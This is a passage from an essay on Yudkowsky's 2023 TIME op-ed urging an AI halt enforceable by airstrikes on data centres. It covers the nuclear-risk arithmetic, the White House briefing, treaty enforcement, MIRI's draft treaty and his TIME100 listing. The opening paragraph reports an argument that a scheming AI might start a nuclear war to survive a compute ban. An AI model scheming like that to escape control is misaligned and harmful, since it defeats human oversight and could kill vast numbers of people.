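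The pseudonymous titotal (2023) argued in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that starting a nuclear war would be an obvious move for a scheming AI if governments were cooperating to deny it computers and it could survive the war somewhere. People who fear such an AI should therefore make nuclear war harder to start, but a promise to risk one over data centres makes it easier.

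Another reader of the forum asked for the two numbers that matter most: how likely a strike on a Chinese data centre would be to cause a large nuclear war, and how much of the risk from AI it would remove. Say that a strike adds a chance *n* of nuclear war, that the war would kill a fraction *f* of humanity, and that the strike lowers the chance of extinction by *d*. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average if

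*d* > *n* × *f*.

If, for illustration, *n* is 20% and *f* is one half, the strike has to lower the chance of extinction by more than 10 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently dangerous cluster will kill everybody, so for him *d* is close to 100. For someone who agrees with the median AI researcher that the total risk is 5%, *d* is at most 5, even if one airstrike removed all of that risk. Counting future generations lowers the threshold, because extinction would prevent them from existing and a nuclear war probably would not.

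Many commenters saw that their underlying disagreement was about the size of the risk. One, who put the risk at about 1%, wrote on LessWrong that the proposals were "deranged" at those odds, but that everyone would want to ban thinking machines if the risk were 50% or more.

### The question at the White House

The op-ed reached the White House a day after publication. A reporter whom Jean-Pierre called Peter brought up AI on 30 March, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies him as its correspondent Peter Doocy.

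Doocy began with the pause letter and asked whether the administration would regulate AI. Jean-Pierre pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" already under way. Doocy then told her that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". She and others laughed. Doocy said, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" and she repeated that there was a process. When he asked whether President Biden worried about AI becoming self-aware, she said the administration took the matter very seriously, and she later thanked him "for the drama".

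Nobody in the exchange mentioned Yudkowsky's name, TIME or airstrikes. The Independent put the briefing on a Friday, but 30 March was a Thursday. Accounts in which Biden answers the question are also wrong. They may confuse the briefing with a meeting five days later, where a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous. He answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (transcript, Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*).

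The laughter bothered some researchers. In his New Scientist article *Facing AI extinction*, Krueger (2023) responded to Doocy's question of whether the worry was crazy with "Unfortunately, the answer is no." He asked why so many of his fellow AI researchers still played down the worry.

The airstrike got more attention elsewhere. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication for people who run data centres, put it in the headline *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Business Insider led with "shut it all down" and Yudkowsky's complaint that the pause letter did not go far enough.

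### Treaty enforcement or violence

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had only been frank about what enforcing any serious treaty involves. One compared the halt with the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that a country that refused to sign it and then openly built such weapons could expect pressure from the members, possibly including military force. He expected governments to try diplomacy and sanctions against a rogue data centre first, and thought that smaller countries would probably give in. A critic replied that attacking a country that never signed a treaty is not enforcing it, and that a phrase like "treaties with teeth" obscures the fact that such attacks are acts of war.

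Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. A forum reader added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and noted that neither attack led to a war. Another reader pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. A strike on China, which has the biggest AI industry outside the United States, would be very different because China is a nuclear power.

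Other critics feared violence by individuals. One predicted that talk of certain doom would lead to terrorist attacks on GPU clusters or AI workers. Yudkowsky had answered a similar charge on 30 March by distinguishing lawful force from unlawful force. Police officers with guns back every law, he wrote, and armies may have to back a treaty, but people who say they oppose violence do not normally mean that they oppose either. He dislikes laws that stop people from building houses, but does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He said he had spelled out the downsides of his proposal so that people could argue honestly about whether to accept them, and that calling a treaty "violence" might itself encourage terrorists.

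Yudkowsky is right that asking governments for a treaty is very different from asking readers to attack anyone. But his claim that a strike on a country outside the treaty would be lawful is harder to defend. International law generally allows force only in self-defence or with the approval of the UN Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, and he did not say which would apply.

### Why he wrote it

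Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the policy. "I expect that we all die," he wrote in the note of 31 March. When Patel asked why he had written the op-ed, he said he had always assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends told him that people outside the technology industry often reacted to the risk by saying that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He had no cleverer purpose than to say what ought to happen, and it seemed foolish and undignified to him not even to do that.

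One forum reader showed the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone but still favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the possibility seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the piece overwrought and noticed gaps in the argument. A sample of four proves little, but their reactions resemble those Yudkowsky had heard about.

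Patel also wondered whether it was too early to call for a halt, since nobody thought the AI of 2023 was dangerous. The call might look like crying wolf, and campaigners could wait for something like GPT-6. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems were not dangerous and thought GPT-5 would more likely than not leave the world intact. But he did not know what it would be able to do, and by then companies might have built AI into everything, making it harder to stop. If the halt came later, smaller improvements in algorithms would also be enough to make AI dangerous. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6, and the AI race has intensified.

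### Later proposals

MIRI has expanded the op-ed's few paragraphs into a draft treaty. In November 2025 its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, and requires monitoring of clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence with less computation, a risk the op-ed had addressed only by proposing to lower the limit on computing power. Like the op-ed, the draft permits force, but in more careful language. Members may use it as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, against both members and non-members. The team acknowledged that the political will for such an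 agreement does not exist yet.

Yudkowsky has not softened his position. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that he said he would call his 2025 book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

Neither of two announcements made on 30 November 2026 comes close to that standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay applies only to Anthropic, which chose it and can end it, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Even the pause letter had asked every laboratory to stop for about four times as long.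 Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI will advance, estimated in December that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The other announcement came from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact", would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham shares Yudkowsky's fear of losing control and his preference for an international answer. But none of the four aims limits the size of a training run, and a company could meet them all while building the system Yudkowsky wants to prevent.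 Burnham plans to seek the compact in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

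## Why TIME listed him and how people responded

No government had adopted the halt Yudkowsky called for when TIME named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI, and none has since. The case for listing him must therefore be that he changed what people talked about.

### How TIME made the list

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, wrote in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023) that the magazine's editors and reporters spent months taking recommendations from dozens of sources. They narrowed hundreds of nominations to 100 people and interviewed nearly all of them. Yudkowsky was evidently among those interviewed, since the profile quotes remarks he made to TIME.

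Naina Bajekal, the executive editor who led the work, said her team wanted industry leaders, people outside the companies who were grappling with ethical questions, and innovators using AI on social problems. TIME said in its press release that it had also asked industry leaders for nominations, but it didn't say who had proposed Yudkowsky.

Jacobs mentions Yudkowsky in a short history of TIME's own AI coverage. He writes that the March essay "prompted discussion in the White House press briefing room" about the administration's plans for AI, referring to the exchange that included laughter. The print version of the letter, *From the Editor*, omits this sentence, but it also omits one about how fast ChatGPT had grown, so TIME was probably saving space.

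TIME published the essay, a reporter asked about its forecast the next day, and TIME then cited the question when it introduced a list that included Yudkowsky, so the question is slightly circular as evidence of his influence. The profile omits better evidence. In February 2023, the month of the selfie that opens the profile, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, had helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took such work seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted to delay human-level AI, but if even half of what Altman wrote is true, Yudkowsky belonged on the list before he wrote anything for TIME.

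TIME has commercial ties to the industry it was judging. Jacobs disclosed that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, and Salesforce, the software company Marc Benioff runs, had invested in AI start-ups. The list included the head of Salesforce's AI business and employees of Meta and Intel, which sponsored TIME events announced in the same press release. These ties don't explain why TIME chose Yudkowsky, because his proposal would have cost all three companies a lot of money.

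### Influence and endorsement

Jacobs called the group "a map of the relationships and power centers driving the development of AI" and said its members' flaws would shape the technology along with their insights. On that reading, being listed means TIME thinks a person influences the development of AI, for better or worse.

Jessica Sibley, TIME's chief executive, used warmer language in the press release. She said TIME's mission was to highlight people and ideas that make the world better and fairer, and that the list would "recognize the individuals leading AI innovation". This makes the list sound like an award, which fits Yudkowsky badly because he wants innovation in the most powerful AI to stop.

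Jacobs's account is the better guide. TIME could not have endorsed everyone on the list, because they contradict one another, and the first sentence of its profile calls Yudkowsky "controversial". Still, people on the list tended to treat it as a prize. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who dispute much of Yudkowsky's argument, both called it an honour, according to Rouse's (2023) report for the university.

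### A "Shaper", not a "Thinker"

TIME sorted the people it chose into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, printed the names by category in September 2023 and listed Yudkowsky among the Shapers.

The newspaper's list looks reliable. Its Leaders and Innovators match those in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023), except that it leaves out Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It also agrees with two institutions' announcements about their own people. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), a notice from the Berkeley research centre that Stuart Russell founded, lists Russell as a Thinker and Dan Hendrycks as a Shaper. MIT Media Lab's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini named to TIME's Most Influential People in AI 2023* lists Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased facial recognition, as a Shaper.

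Jacobs doesn't define the categories, but the people in each make the difference fairly clear. Most of the Thinkers are researchers. The Shapers are mostly people who try to change the rules or public opinion. They include two members of the US Congress, ministers from Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, the policy chiefs of OpenAI and Anthropic, an organiser of African content moderators, and an artist who was suing the makers of AI image generators. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) listed Russell again, this time as a Shaper, and introduced him as co-founder of an association for safe and ethical AI.

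So TIME classed Yudkowsky by the campaigning he was doing in 2023. It could also have defended listing him among the Thinkers, since the profile calls him one of the founders of alignment research and that category included two younger specialists in the field, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who was then leading OpenAI's alignment work. But Yudkowsky had stopped expecting his research to succeed, and Jacobs introduces him as an "AI safety advocate".

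### The company TIME gave him

Several other people on the list also worried about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". Hundreds of scientists and executives, including Altman, signed it.

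Signing that sentence did not commit anyone to stopping AI development. Altman went on building AI. Hendrycks became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* recounts that in 2021 he predicted Musk would return to the field in 2023. Russell did ask for a pause, and TIME reported that he felt more optimistic than a decade earlier because the pause letter and similar warnings had made governments willing to listen. Yudkowsky had noticed the same change in mood but remained almost certain of extinction. He differed from these people in his confidence and his remedy.

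TIME also listed people who thought the whole worry was mistaken. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was one of the Thinkers. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued that evolution gave humans their urge to dominate and that intelligence alone would not give a machine that urge. The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the Leaders, wrote an essay in June 2023 titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. In it, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not alive and wants nothing. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on an urge to dominate, but it assumes the AI would pursue some goal, and Andreessen denied that it would have any.

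Other critics on the list thought talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. The best known were Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, all listed as Thinkers. They had written a paper arguing that large language models entrench social inequality, and Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs at Google in the dispute over it. Two days after Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared, they and a fourth co-author published a reply to the pause letter. They accused its supporters of hyping AI with imagined future dangers while companies were exploiting workers and spreading biased systems.

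### Whether talk of doom helps AI companies

Mitchell makes a sharper charge, which TIME had reported before it made the AI list. Perrigo's *Margaret Mitchell*, her entry in the magazine's general list of influential people in April 2023, places her in a camp that considers AI less powerful than many people claim and thinks talk of it ending the world "actually (if perversely) helps the companies promoting it". Her September entry in the AI list introduces her as a critic of the lack of diversity at AI companies.

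Talk of AI ending the world could help AI companies in a few ways. It makes their products seem extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. Politicians who focus on superintelligence also have less time to address biased hiring software. Andreessen, who disagrees with Mitchell on most issues, added that large companies might welcome strict safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them.

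The charge does not explain Yudkowsky's motives. No AI company could profit from the halt, because it would end the company's main business, and it would not protect big firms from small ones, because it would apply to everybody. The charge has some force against an executive who warns about extinction and keeps training larger models.

But Mitchell's point is about effects, and a sincere warning can still help the people it is aimed at. Altman's remark is the best evidence for it. If Yudkowsky's writing drew founders and investors into the field, his two decades of warnings helped create the companies he now wants to shut down. That would be a reason to doubt the warnings as a strategy, but it wouldn't affect whether they are correct.

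The charge of distraction is easier to test. An essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, makes a moderate version of it, arguing that people shouldn't dismiss the nightmare scenarios but shouldn't let them crowd out more immediate concerns such as racist policing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi looked for this effect in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their limited time.

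### Reaction to the list

Reporters who covered the list in September wrote more about other people than about Yudkowsky. Gizmodo complained of a "heavy corporate bent" and singled out Mitchell, Gebru and Bender as critics of AI on the list. It also wrote about the creator of *Black Mirror*, Grimes and a manga author who can't draw, but never mentioned Yudkowsky. The Daily Tribune gave only his name and job. TIME's press release highlighted dozens of people but not Yudkowsky, and it also left out Russell and Hendrycks. Neither Gizmodo nor the Daily Tribune objected to his inclusion.

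Gizmodo supported its complaint that business dominated the list with a count of 43 chief executives, but it had misread TIME's count of 43 "CEOs, founders and co-founders". Going by job titles, only about two dozen people on the list were chief executives. The total gets close to 43 only if it includes founders of nonprofits, such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Yudkowsky, so Gizmodo's figure seems to include Yudkowsky, who wanted much of the AI industry shut down. The complaint still has some basis, because company executives and investors make up most of the Leaders category.

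### The listing as a credential

MIRI mentions the listing in Yudkowsky's official biography, directly after crediting him with helping to bring the risk of extinction to mainstream audiences. A place on a list of influential people is reasonable evidence for that claim.

On its author page, his publisher, Hachette, puts the TIME list first, ahead of a New York Times feature on twelve people behind modern AI, a Washington Post piece on the field's rival factions, his TED talk and his nearly 200,000 followers on X. These are all signs of attention, but a reader deciding whether to trust a book that predicts human extinction might mistake them for expert approval, which TIME never gave. Hachette also leaves out the year of the list, and TIME has published a new one every year since 2023.

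Many of the people whose work Yudkowsky wants to stop are still on the list. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) opens with Altman and two of his OpenAI colleagues, followed by Musk and then Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. MIRI's biography of Yudkowsky cites only the 2023 list, which suggests that he has not been listed again, though the page may be out of date.
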